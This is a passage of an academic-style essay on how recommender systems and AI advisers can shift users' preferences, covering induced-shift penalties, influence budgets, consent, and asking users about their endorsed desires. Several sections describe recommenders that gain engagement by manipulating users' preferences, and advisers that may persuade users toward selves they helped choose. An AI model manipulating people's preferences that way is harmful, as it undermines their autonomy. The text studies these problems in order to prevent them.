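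Apart from the labels, this is the same mathematical problem as the outrage feed, so an objective that chooses between the options by these numbers alone will give the same answer in both cases. Real-time reward favors both the course and the outrage. ParetoUD rules out both, which keeps the app from making Mara angry but also from teaching her about quartets.

Carroll and colleagues make the same point with two other cases. In one, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. In the other, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on the couch. Both people dislike the intervention beforehand and want it afterwards. Afterwards, Bob would even want to be shown conspiracy theories if he stopped believing in them, and Diana would want to be nudged when she is too tired to welcome it. The paper gives the two cases identical numbers and argues that,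 if the trainer should nudge Diana and the system should leave Bob alone, no rule based only on this structure can get both cases right.

One reply is that the model leaves out how Mara's preferences changed. The music course helps her notice more, while the outrage feed exploits her anger. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might separate such cases, but they doubt that designers could get all the relevant facts from people, especially in the form of rewards. That is a good practical objection, but the ratings still don't show how the change came about. Christman would ask whether Mara would feel alienated from her new taste if she learned its history, and Mele would ask whether the process bypassed her judgement.

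The model can represent some of this information. A designer can score whole histories of states, cognitive states and actions, so she could penalise the app for a change that followed an evening Mara never asked for but not for one that followed a course Mara signed up for. But the designer would have to decide which histories deserve a penalty. Mara also can't directly express an attitude towards a change in her reward function, because her reward functions rate what happens in the world. She can rate the outrage feed 2, but she can't record that she would hate to become someone who rates it 10. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

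### Penalising shifts away from a baseline

A designer could also measure how far the system has moved Mara's preferences from the course they would have taken without its influence. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) built a recommender that works this way.

They begin with records of what earlier recommenders showed users and what the users chose. They train a model on these records to estimate each user's preferences at the next step, and judge the estimate by how well it predicts her next choice. They then use the model to simulate how users' preferences would change under a new recommender, before anyone deploys it.

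Next they define "safe shifts", changes they trust not to be particularly harmful. A crude definition allows no change from the user's initial preferences. A better one allows the changes she would undergo if a recommender showed her random content, which they call natural preference shifts. Ideally, they would compare the user with a version of herself who could see everything on offer and had full control over how her preferences evolved. Random content is a rough substitute, because at least no recommender has selected it.

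When a user chooses an item $x_t$, the penalised system scores it three times:

$$\hat r(x_t, u_t) + \nu_1\, \hat r(x_t, u_0) + \nu_2\, \hat r(x_t, u_t^{\text{rnd}})$$

Here $\hat r$ is the value of engaging with the item according to a given set of preferences, $u_t$ is her present preferences, $u_0$ is her initial ones, and $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ is those she would have had with random content. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ determine how much the safe shifts count. In their experiments, Carroll and colleagues weighted all three terms equally.

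Suppose that random content would leave Mara as she is now. Once the app has changed her, an evening of outrage scores 10 + 2 + 2 = 14. A quiet evening without the change scores 6 + 6 + 6 = 18, so over a long enough period the system keeps the quiet feed. But the penalty doesn't rule out changing her. If the outrage feed could make her rate it 15, it would score 15 + 2 + 2 = 19 and beat the quiet feed, so the system would have a reason to prefer the more drastic change.

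Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, since nobody can observe real people's preferences directly. Each simulated user's preferences were a point on a circle, and everyone started near the same point. In some regions of the circle, users chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting their preferences there. The table gives average totals for four recommenders that learned from the simulated users themselves.

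| Value of the chosen items | Short-sighted, no penalty | Far-sighted, no penalty | Short-sighted, penalty | Far-sighted, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By preferences under random content | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the far-sighted recommender drove users into one small region and got the most engagement of the four, but users' choices there were worth roughly nothing by their initial preferences. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though a company that depends on advertising might disagree.

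The higher sum is weak evidence for the method, because the penalised systems were maximising that same sum. The method also worked when the far-sighted recommender trained only on the learned model of users, which is more encouraging. On the original simulated users, that recommender scored 15.52 with the penalty and only 3.36 without it. However, the learned model overestimated the sum for the manipulative recommender in the table, giving 8.91 instead of 6.33, although it still ranked that recommender below the penalised one.

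None of this shows how often real recommenders manipulate people. The experimenters designed an environment in which a far-sighted system would gain by manipulating users. They also assumed that the system knew how preferences lead to choices, and they took the users' psychology from an economic model in which people drift towards preferences that are more convenient to have. Real people's preferences may change for other reasons, such as changes in their beliefs about the world.

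### Which baseline?

Random content is a peculiar standard for what is natural, because it depends on what people upload, and some upload outrage because earlier recommenders rewarded it. Suppose a random recommender gave Mara the outrage feed on half of her evenings. Since one such evening changes her, she would have a 127 in 128 chance of changing within a week, and her natural ratings would then almost certainly be 1 and 10. By the end of the week, an evening of outrage would score 10 + 2 + 10 = 22 for a changed Mara, and a quiet evening would score only 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 for an unchanged one, so the penalty would now favour the outrage feed.

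The designer could instead compare Mara with a version of herself who doesn't use the app, but then the result depends on what that version does with her evenings. She might read, or she might switch to a rival app with an even angrier feed. If she switched, the company could defend almost any feed as an improvement. Using her initial preferences as the baseline avoids such guesses but treats every change as suspect, including changes that come from growing up.

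Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, think that penalising the wrong kind of shift is a promising idea but that the random baseline is a poor way to implement it. Their main objection, which applies to other baselines too, is that distance from a baseline measures how much someone has changed, but people welcome some changes. If Mara wants to become a reader and the app helps her, a system that penalises the shift may hold her to the preferences she is trying to change.

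### Endorsement with an influence budget

Kanwal and Tran combine a limit on influence with a requirement of endorsement. Their system pursues its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only by policies that satisfy several constraints. The constraint they call reflective endorsement is

$$J_{\text{refl}}(\tau) = D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

where $\tau$ is the whole course of events, $\theta_T$ is the person's preference state at the end, $D_{\text{refl}}$ is how dissatisfied she is with those events when she looks back, and $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is the most dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate. She is dissatisfied to the extent that she would prefer some other course of events that was readily available.

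Kanwal and Tran don't specify an exact measure of dissatisfaction. A simple one is the number of points Mara thinks she missed. After a week of outrage, she rates every evening 10 and can't think of a better week, so her dissatisfaction is 0 and the outrage feed passes even if the designer tolerates no dissatisfaction. A quiet week passes too, because it leaves her with her old ratings. But if the app shows her three quiet evenings and then switches to outrage, she thinks she missed 9 points on each quiet evening, or 27 in total. A strict designer would therefore allow the app to change Mara on the first evening but not on the fourth.

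The constraint on influence has to rule this out. It compares the system's policy $\pi$ with a baseline policy $\pi_0$ by the distance $d$ between the average preference states they lead to at each time $t$:

$$\Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

The policy is admissible only if

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) \le B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) \le \delta_{\max} \ \text{ for all } t$$

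$B$ is a budget for the total influence, and $\delta_{\max}$ is a cap on the influence at any one time. If the baseline is the quiet feed and we add up the differences in Mara's two ratings, the outrage feed moves her by 5 + 8 = 13. If we measure after each of seven evenings, the total is 91. A budget of 40 would rule this out, but the app could still change her on the fifth evening, because only three measurements would then count, for a total of 39. A cap below 13 would rule out that change too.

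Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits how far Mara may be from the baseline at any time, however slowly she got there. The formula also compares averages, so if a policy were equally likely to push her to either political extreme, the average could stay in the middle and the system would seem to have no influence on her politics. Carroll and colleagues avoid this problem in their 2024 paper by defining influence as any difference in the probabilities of the paths her preferences could take.

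The music course also moves Mara by 13, so the same budget rules it out if the baseline is her old playlists. Kanwal and Tran allow the baseline to vary with the context and suggest that an educational system might use a human tutor as its standard. If a tutor would have given Mara the same love of quartets, the difference from the baseline is 0 and the course is admissible. This is the right answer, but the designer gets it by deciding in advance that the course is education and the feed is not, which the test was supposed to help her decide.

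Some of the other constraints would prevent particular kinds of manipulation. One requires that the system not increase factual errors in the beliefs that influence a person's preferences. This would rule out an outrage feed full of invented stories, but not one full of carefully selected true stories. Another limits conflict between a person's short-term wants and her deeper commitments. A system could satisfy it by helping Mara scroll less, but it could also persuade her to stop minding that she scrolls. Kanwal and Tran seem to intend for the short-term wants to change, but their formula measures only how much the two conflict.

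They also concede that using no intervention as the baseline is suitable for limiting manipulation but fails when a person's existing course already reflects structural harm, such as discrimination, addiction or violence. In such cases, they say, intervention may be necessary to preserve the person's agency. Asha's preference for sewing is an example. If her job app showed her women who work as electricians and she began to want the apprenticeship, the app would have moved her away from the baseline and used up some of its budget. An app that kept showing her sewing jobs would have used up none, because the town had already shaped her preference.

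A designer could make an exception for changes that people ask for. The unwilling addict could then use an app to weaken his craving, and this wouldn't count as undue influence because he wanted to lose the craving before he opened the app. But Asha and the deferential wife may never ask to want something else. To help them by changing what they want, the designer would need some other reason to think their present course is harmful. Kanwal and Tran accept that designers can't avoid such judgements and want them stated openly.

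### Changes that people steer themselves

The alignment researcher Nora Ammann tries to explain, without comparison to a baseline, what makes some changes in a person's values acceptable. She judges a change by how it comes about, not by whether the new values are good, because the change also alters the standards the person would judge it by. In her view, a change is legitimate to the extent that the person determines it themselves and can still slow, stop or redirect it.

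One of her examples is a man who falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something. He spends weeks listening attentively and gradually comes to love jazz. A woman, Elsa, also comes to love jazz, but only because she joins a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques on its members. They end up with the same taste, and there is nothing wrong with loving jazz, so the objection must be to what the cult did to Elsa. The man acts on what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls a proleptic reason, a partial and indirect grasp of a value he can't yet fully appreciate.

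Ammann's account distinguishes the music course from the outrage feed even though the ratings are the same. If Mara signs up for the course because she suspects there is more to quartets than she can hear, and knows she can drop out, she is steering the change. She can't steer the change the outrage feed makes, because it happens in one evening, before she knows about it.

Recommenders rarely work that fast, and Ammann is less sure about slower cases. She imagines Finley, who has no particular opinion about jazz until a recommender shows them many videos about it. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed with jazz. Finley had no earlier suspicion that jazz was worth exploring, the company's financial interests probably shaped the recommendations, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use. But nobody coerced Finley, who could have stopped watching. Ammann thinks the case has features of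 both legitimate and illegitimate change, and that judging it requires considering more than self-determination.

Finley's case shows a problem with relying on a person's ability to stop. Suppose Mara's app adds one angry video to the quiet feed each week. She could close the app on any evening, but in the early weeks she sees no reason to. By the time the feed is mostly outrage, she likes it and doesn't want to stop. She could have redirected the change at any point, but the change removed her motive for doing so. Ammann can reply that the feed exploited Mara's psychology and so weakened her ability to reflect. That is plausible, but it brings back the question of which influences weaken reflection and which only give people something new to like.

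Ammann's account, like the test for bypassing, is hard to apply to children. She calls it provisional and says she wants to test it on parenting and education.

A reader of Ammann's work objected that a change can be acceptable even if the person can't correct its course. He compared it to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping midway would be dangerous. If both the person's present self and a wiser future self would approve of the crossing, he saw nothing wrong with it. Ammann took this seriously, but she doubted that each person has only one such wiser self, and she didn't know how anyone could find out what that self would accept. She admitted that her standard would sometimes rule out good changes. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the process was somehow legitimate for each of them. She still thinks that giving up the standard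 would risk much worse outcomes.

The bridge itself seems easy to accommodate. Someone who checks into a clinic that will not let him leave for a month has chosen to give up control for a while, and that choice is part of how he steers his life. So the account could count a change as self-determined if the person chose it in advance and understood that they would not be able to stop it. This would also cover Mara's case if she asked the app to lock her out of the outrage feed for a year, whatever she said in the meantime.

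### Asking before the change

Such decisions express a person's preferences about how her own preferences should change. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes these preference-change preferences from meta-preferences, such as Mara's wish not to want to scroll. For example, Mara might be happy for a teacher to change her taste in music but object to an app changing it by making her anxious. This is close to procedural independence, except that Mara herself says which influences are acceptable.

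Franklin and colleagues argue that we need meta-preferences even to define idealised preferences. A theory that defines Mara's idealised preferences as what she would want if she were calm and fully informed assumes that she trusts her calm judgement most. But some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and a system that removed the emotion to idealise those preferences would impose someone else's standard. Franklin and colleagues add in a note that a weak meta-preference should not override a strong first-order preference, which agrees with how Armstrong would weigh them.

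Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could use such preferences directly if it could predict how an item would change a user, by asking for her consent before showing it. They compare this with film classification, which lets viewers know what a film contains before they see it. Before the first evening of outrage, the app would tell Mara that the feed is likely to make her enjoy anger more and quiet things less, and she would probably decline. Before the music course, it would tell her that she may lose patience with background playlists, and she might well accept. Her answers would distinguish the two cases, so the designer would not have to decide which one was education.

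The app would need good predictions for this, and Carroll and colleagues' learned model of users is only a first step. It would also have to decide when to ask. A single angry video hardly changes anyone, and Mara would soon stop reading the warnings if they appeared before every clip. But if the app asked only about large changes, it could cause a large change through many small ones without asking her. To prevent this, it would have to predict the combined effect of the whole sequence of videos and ask her about that at the start.

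Ashton and Franklin admit that consent would not end manipulation, because a recommender could try to change the meta-preferences too. The app might spend a month showing Mara videos about brave people who let themselves be transformed, and then ask whether it may transform her. They believe meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, so a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy. They also say nobody knows how easily a recommender could change meta-preferences. If Friedman is right that socialisation may shape people's higher-order attitudes more than their first-order desires, changing them might be fairly easy.

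A designer could use only the meta-preferences that Mara had before she opened the app. That would protect them from the app, but it would lock in her old views about change just as initial reward locks in her old ratings. The designer could instead let Mara revise them and train the recommender so that it gets no credit for engagement it gains by changing them. Ashton and Franklin describe other researchers' work on objectives of this kind, which stop a system from changing preferences to raise its score. The recommender would then have no incentive to change Mara's meta-preferences, though it could still do so as a side effect of what it showed her.

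## Inferring endorsed preferences from behaviour and from questions

A recommender has to find out what Mara endorses now before it can serve those preferences or ask her to approve a change in them. It could try to infer them from her behaviour, or it could ask her. Frankfurt's addicts show that behaviour can be useless as evidence, because a man who can't resist a craving takes the drug whether or not he approves of the craving. But Mara can resist her desire to scroll. She eventually stops, and some nights she doesn't open the app at all, so her behaviour might reveal something about what she thinks of that desire.

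### An impulsive and a reflective user

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model the user of a video app as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current video. System 2 looks ahead and cares about how the whole evening goes. Whenever a video appeals to system 1, the user goes on to watch another, whatever system 2 prefers. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to continue. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, knowing that system 1 may keep the user watching.

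The model has four parameters. A video is worth $\bar v$ on average to system 2 while system 2 is still interested, and $W$ is the value of what the user could be doing instead. After each video, system 2 remains interested with probability $q$. A video appeals to system 1 with probability $p$, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness, a word also used for snacks like potato chips.

A visit to the app has two phases. In the first, system 2 is interested. This phase lasts $1/(1-q)$ videos on average, and each gives system 2 a net gain of $\bar v - W$. In the second, system 2 has had enough but system 1 keeps going, for $p/(1-p)$ videos on average. Each of these costs $W$, because the user gets nothing from it and could be doing something else. So

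$$\text{videos} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \text{net value} = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the net value would be negative, system 2 keeps her off the app and both figures are 0.

Suppose that a video is worth 2 to Mara's system 2 and that her time is worth 1. The table shows what happens as the app changes its feed. (The numbers are invented.)

| Feed | $q$ | $p$ | Videos per visit | Net value to system 2 |
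|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Too moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Two of these feeds keep Mara watching for nine videos, but one is worth nine times as much to her as the other. The app can't tell them apart by the average length of her visits. If it gradually made the feed more moreish, her visits would get longer and it would seem to be pleasing her more. Her visits are longest when $p$ is 5/6, at ten videos and a net value of 0. If the feed becomes any more moreish, she stops coming altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the feed with the longest visits always gives system 2 a net value of 0. The company in their model wants to make users happy, but it mistakes long visits for happy ones.

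Behaviour is still a good guide in some conditions. If system 1 plays no part, changes that hold system 2's interest for longer also make visits more valuable. More moreish videos can also be better ones. Suppose that the value of a video to Mara rises with its moreishness, to $2 + 0.8p$. Raising $p$ from 0 to 0.5 then lengthens her visits from five videos to six and raises their net value from 5 to 6. Raising it again to 0.8 lengthens them to nine videos but lowers their net value to 4.2, so visit length, which was reliable at first, becomes misleading.

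In the model, system 2 decides whether to open the app, so that decision is also informative. If Mara keeps coming back, she expects to gain on balance. If she stays away, the feed could be either dull or too hard to stop using. Real apps weaken this evidence by sending notifications, which can appeal to system 1 before the user has decided to open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms could use small amounts of other data to learn which kind of content they have.

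Even all four numbers would not be enough to determine what Mara endorses. Kleinberg and colleagues choose to treat system 2's preferences as the user's actual ones, but these are preferences about videos and time, not about desires. Frankfurt's wanton, who doesn't care which of his desires moves him, could have a very competent system 2. Someone may also be glad to get carried away now and then, as Mara is when her sister sends her videos. In the model, everything she watches after system 2 loses interest is a loss, whether or not she approves of such evenings.

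### What twelve seconds of watching can show

In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026) argues that recommenders designed to rely mainly on clicks, likes and viewing time can't track people's second-order desires, and so lead people to act on desires they don't endorse. He imagines skipping one video and watching the next for twelve seconds. He may have enjoyed it or hated it, or it may have caught his eye although he thinks such videos are a waste of time. Or his spouse may have started talking to him. A system that records only the twelve seconds can't distinguish these cases, and will probably show him more videos of the same kind.

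More behavioural data would not help much in inferring endorsed preferences. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, points out that quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less between people, which makes them easier to predict. A system trained to predict behaviour will therefore learn these reactions better than it learns considered judgements.

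Brown's argument works for clicks and viewing time, but some behaviour reveals more. He cites an experiment in which the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let people set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Nobody paid them to set limits, yet 78 per cent set ones that constrained them and kept using them into the final weeks. Average phone use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. Someone who locks herself out of an app is acting on a wish not to be moved by a certain desire later, which is close to a second-order volition. She may only want the time for something else, so the limit doesn't prove that she disowns the desire. But it is much better evidence than twelve seconds of watching, and a recommender could collect it if it offered such limits.

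Brown also thinks that recommenders can help people find out who they are. He argues that being authentic requires understanding oneself as well as acting on the desires one endorses, and that people often learn about themselves from others. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and bisexual characters, and Spotify offered her a playlist it described as "sapphic". The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to letting algorithms make up our minds for us. Brown replies that the recommendations prompted House to ask a question about herself, which she answered without deferring to them.

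However, people can draw the wrong conclusion from what an app shows them. Brown invents Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills up with posts for conservative Muslim women. She decides that she must still behave like a conservative, and sees less of her family in order to change. But the app may have picked the posts because of her neighbourhood. Farah endorses distancing herself from her relatives, but she would have reason to reconsider if she learned why she saw the posts. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain which similarities between users led to a recommendation, because Farah can't tell from "People like you watched this" whether she shares those users' habits or only their postcode.

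His two claims are in some tension. The recommender that can't detect House's second-order desires may help create them. If it does, its influence is one of those that a test of procedural independence has to assess. A good explanation would help here too, since House could consider her new view of herself in light of how she came to it.

### Three tests of asking

When behaviour reveals little about which preferences people endorse, the obvious alternative is to ask them. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown based on predicted engagement, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked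 questions about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. Users could answer yes, indifferent or no.

People liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological set. The political tweets it chose were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm, which relies on users' behaviour, made people spend more time on the site. So for politics, at least, what held people's attention differed from what they said they wanted.

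Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. Each feed was drawn from only about twenty tweets, which may have included few civil ones from opponents that the reader would have welcomed.

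The question measured a stated preference about tweets. A reader who says yes to a post mocking her opponents has not said whether she is glad that she enjoys it. She may wish she enjoyed it less, in which case a feed built from her answers would serve a desire she disowns. The algorithm also influences her answers, since Milli and colleagues note that over time it affects which accounts people follow, and so which tweets appear in the chronological set as well.

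Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, come closer to asking about endorsement. They built systems that made personalised recommendations in real time, based either on a person's actual preferences or on what she would ideally want, and compared them in a pre-registered experiment with 6,488 people. Recommendations based on ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but people felt better off and were more likely to say their time was well spent.

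This is encouraging for a designer who wants to serve reflective preferences, because it suggests that people appreciate the results as well as the idea. An ideal preference is not quite a second-order endorsement, though, since Mara might name documentaries as her ideal only because she thinks they are good for people. She could also say afterwards that the evening was well spent without having any view about her desires. And a bookseller's campaign can produce an ideal as easily as a craving, so the experiment doesn't test procedural independence.

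Both studies collected people's answers on particular occasions. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) wanted to keep asking while people browse. Their system, also called Compass, is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. Users name things they want to see more of or avoid. Compass drafts a description of each preference. When it is unsure whether a video matches, it asks the user and refines the description. If someone dislikes a video after watching several of the same kind, Compass may suggest a new preference. It also periodically shows users a summary of what they have been watching.

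YouTube's recommender learns mostly from behaviour, so Compass has to translate people's answers into behaviour. When fewer than 6 per cent of recent videos match something the user wants more of, Compass searches for such videos in a background tab, plays them and likes them. If that doesn't work quickly enough, it inserts matching videos directly into the feed. It also removes videos the user has asked to avoid.

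Barua and colleagues tested Compass over ten days with fifteen people, in up to five half-hour sessions each. Eight had the full system. The other seven could state the same kinds of preferences on a separate page, but they had to remember to update them and to press a button when the feed drifted.

| Average per person | Full system | Separate page only |
|---|---|---|
| Times they refined a preference | 11.5 | 0.14 |
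| Share of videos matching what they wanted more of | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watching time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Feeling of control over the feed, as they rated it | 5.28 | 4.19 |

People with the full system also rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but these differences were not statistically significant. Both groups found their version easy to use. Barua and colleagues recruited a small sample through personal connections and from a university population, and ten days is too short to show whether people would keep answering once the novelty wore off. The share of matching videos was also higher partly because Compass actively supplies them, so the higher share would not by itself show that people had reflected well.

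Barua and colleagues use "reflective preferences" for preferences that emerge as people consider their goals and values. Participants mostly entered topics, such as Beatles history, New York restaurants and the Champions League, and rarely mentioned compulsive use or the pace of the feed. Wanting more videos about the Beatles is an ordinary first-order desire, even if stated after some thought. A request to avoid something can express a second-order desire, as when someone wants to stop watching gaming clips because they draw her in too easily. But participants mainly used such requests to avoid videos they found bad, including violent and AI-generated ones, and the full system did no better than the separate page at keeping out unwanted content. The study therefore shows that people will state and refine preferences if the questions appear in the feed, but it hardly tests whether a system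 can learn which of their desires they disown.

### What asking costs

Most people don't want to configure a feed. Brown cites research by Jonathan Stray and colleagues that found many users see no value in the controls they already have. In the Compass study, one participant who had only the separate page forgot it existed, and another couldn't tell whether their preferences were too vague for the system to understand. Frequent questions also have drawbacks. Milli and colleagues could not rule out that people tired of judging some twenty tweets in a row, and few users would tolerate such a survey every evening.

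A question is more worth asking the longer its answer stays useful. Suppose that Mara's recommender earns one point for each evening on which it serves what she endorses, and that it assigns a 60 per cent probability to her endorsing scrolling. If it plays videos without asking, its expected score is 0.6 points an evening. If it asks, and her answer has a 90 per cent chance of being right, its expected score is 0.9. The gain of 0.3 points an evening outweighs a one-off annoyance of 2 points within seven evenings, provided that she doesn't change her mind. A question about one video can't make up for the same annoyance unless the answer also applies to many others. This favours asking rarely and about general matters, such as whether she wants to be someone who scrolls. But people are more likely to misdescribe themselves when answering general questions, and more likely to make up their answers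 on the spot. In Brown's example, an unhappy lawyer first wants to be a painter after a colleague asks whether she had always seen herself working as a lawyer.

The recommender also needs a rule for when Mara ignores a question. If it relies on her behaviour instead, it treats her as endorsing whatever she does, and it may be most wrong about people who are too absorbed in the feed to answer.

Asking also makes discoveries less likely. House would not have requested a sapphic playlist before she knew she might like one, so an app that played only what she asked for would never have led her to consider it. Brown suggests that an app could instead tell users what it has noticed and ask whether they want more of it. Mara's app might tell her that she lingers on gardening videos and ask whether she would like to see others. This can still surprise her, but it also lets the app choose which facts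 about herself she thinks about.

### Advisers that reason with the user

An AI adviser could ask Mara questions less often if it built a profile of the person she wants to be and kept using it. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, examines advisers of this kind. Such an adviser has one model of the user as she is and another of her aspirational self, the person she hopes to become. When she asks for advice, it gives the answer most likely to bring her closer to that self.

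People's ideas of who they want to be are often vague, romanticised or contradictory, and they change. Suppose Mara reads novels for three months and then tells her adviser she doesn't care about being a reader. If the adviser keeps the original profile, which Lang calls dropping anchor, it may keep pushing her to become someone she no longer wants to be. If it accepts whatever she says, which he calls chasing the horizon, she can abandon any aspiration as soon as it becomes tiresome.

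Lang distinguishes three explanations for what Mara says. The profile may have been wrong from the start. She may have changed her mind. Or she may still want to be a reader but deny it, perhaps without realising, because that is more comfortable than admitting she has lapsed. If she is honest and knows herself, the first two are fairly easy to tell apart, since she would say in the first case that she never cared about reading and in the second that she no longer does. But in the third case she could say either. A person who finds a commitment too hard may conclude, sometimes correctly, that it is too demanding for anyone.

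Lang proposes that the adviser reason with the user instead of obeying either her or its profile of her. It would ask Mara when she stopped caring about novels and what she was feeling when it last suggested one, and remind her of what she said three months ago. Both sides would have to give reasons. The adviser would demand more justification for a sudden, large and hard-to-explain change than for a slight one. It could not overrule her, but it would not revise its profile until she had supported the change with reasons.

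An adviser of this kind would be more likely than Frankfurt's test to detect what happened to Beth, the philosopher whose dean had her brainwashed. It would remember her old values and ask why they had vanished in a week. It would question a religious convert just as closely, but he could explain himself, which he couldn't do with a system that only flagged abrupt changes. Mara would also help form her profile, so it would be less likely to hold her to an old answer.

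The adviser would still have a good deal of power over Mara. If it keeps recommending novels until she gives a reason it accepts, she has to justify her tastes to a machine that is probably better at arguing than she is. It could also persuade her, by accident or design, and she would then endorse a self that the adviser had helped to choose. Lang wants the adviser to explain how it actually arrived at its doubts, but he acknowledges complaints that language models give reasons after the fact that differ from the process that produced their answers. A more modest adviser could ask Mara once, note her answer and then do as she wishes, which would respect her more but do less to protect her from her own excuses.

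Reasoning also favours desires that people can defend. Lang recommends that the adviser support by default the outlook a person endorses after deliberation, while remaining open to the possibility that a conflicting outlook is the beginning of something better. He cites Huck Finn as an example of such a conflicting outlook. But all the reasons Huck can state are reasons to turn Jim in. If an adviser asked him to justify changing his mind, he could say only that he would feel bad if he turned Jim in, and he would agree that this was no justification.

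## How reliable people's reports of endorsement are

An adviser that asks people for reasons, as Lang's does, treats their ability to defend an attitude as a sign that they hold it. In 2005 the cognitive scientists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, with two colleagues, published an experiment that casts doubt on this assumption. They asked people to choose between two faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu 2026) recounts that people noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made. This failure is called choice blindness.

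### Defending a choice one did not make

Wu repeated the experiment with the task used to teach language models what people prefer. Fifty people online each compared 20 pairs of AI-written answers and picked the better one. After four of these choices, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked why. They did not object to 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One person chose an answer that connected Lucifer's name with the planet Venus, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate" although it said Lucifer was a planet.

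Suppose that Mara's app has a record that she endorses scrolling, which has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and asks her why she does. If she would always defend an attitude she really had, and would defend one she didn't have as often as Wu's participants did, then her defence favours the record by

$$\frac{P(\text{defends it} \mid \text{record right})}{P(\text{defends it} \mid \text{record wrong})} = \frac{1}{0.91} \approx 1.1$$

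The app should raise its estimate from 60 per cent to about 62. Her reasons would be stronger evidence if she cared about the subject. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall and colleagues secretly reversed people's answers to a survey about moral questions, and Wu reports that people noticed between 33 and 50 per cent of the reversals. If people noticed 50 per cent, the likelihood ratio would be 2, and the app's estimate would rise from 60 to 75 per cent.

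Some of Wu's participants probably noticed more than they said at the time. Nine never objected during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Others accepted the swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice. Participants were judging unfamiliar text for pay, so they had little motive to object. A system that records only their answers can't distinguish people who missed the swap from people who noticed it but didn't bother to object.

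People sometimes shift towards the answer they wrongly think they gave. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) tested this during a close general election in Sweden. The researchers asked people how they would vote and surveyed them on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. They then used sleight of hand to alter the replies, putting each person in the opposite camp, and asked people to explain their views. People detected no more than 22 per cent of the altered replies. When the researchers asked again how they would vote, some people's intentions had changed.

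Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, used the same method in Argentina, in person and online, and found no change in voting intentions. People were less confident about altered replies than about their real ones, even when they didn't notice the alteration. So false feedback doesn't reliably change what people intend to do, and asking how sure they are may reveal some errors that don't show in their explanations.

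*Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback made people see themselves, at least momentarily, as more open to competing candidates. It favours the explanation that people infer their reasons from the answers they believe they gave. It also notes that the feedback was positive, and that people might have reacted differently if the experimenters had called them wishy-washy instead of open-minded. Similarly, Mara may agree more easily with an app that congratulates her on her love of comedy than with one that tells her she can't stop watching it.

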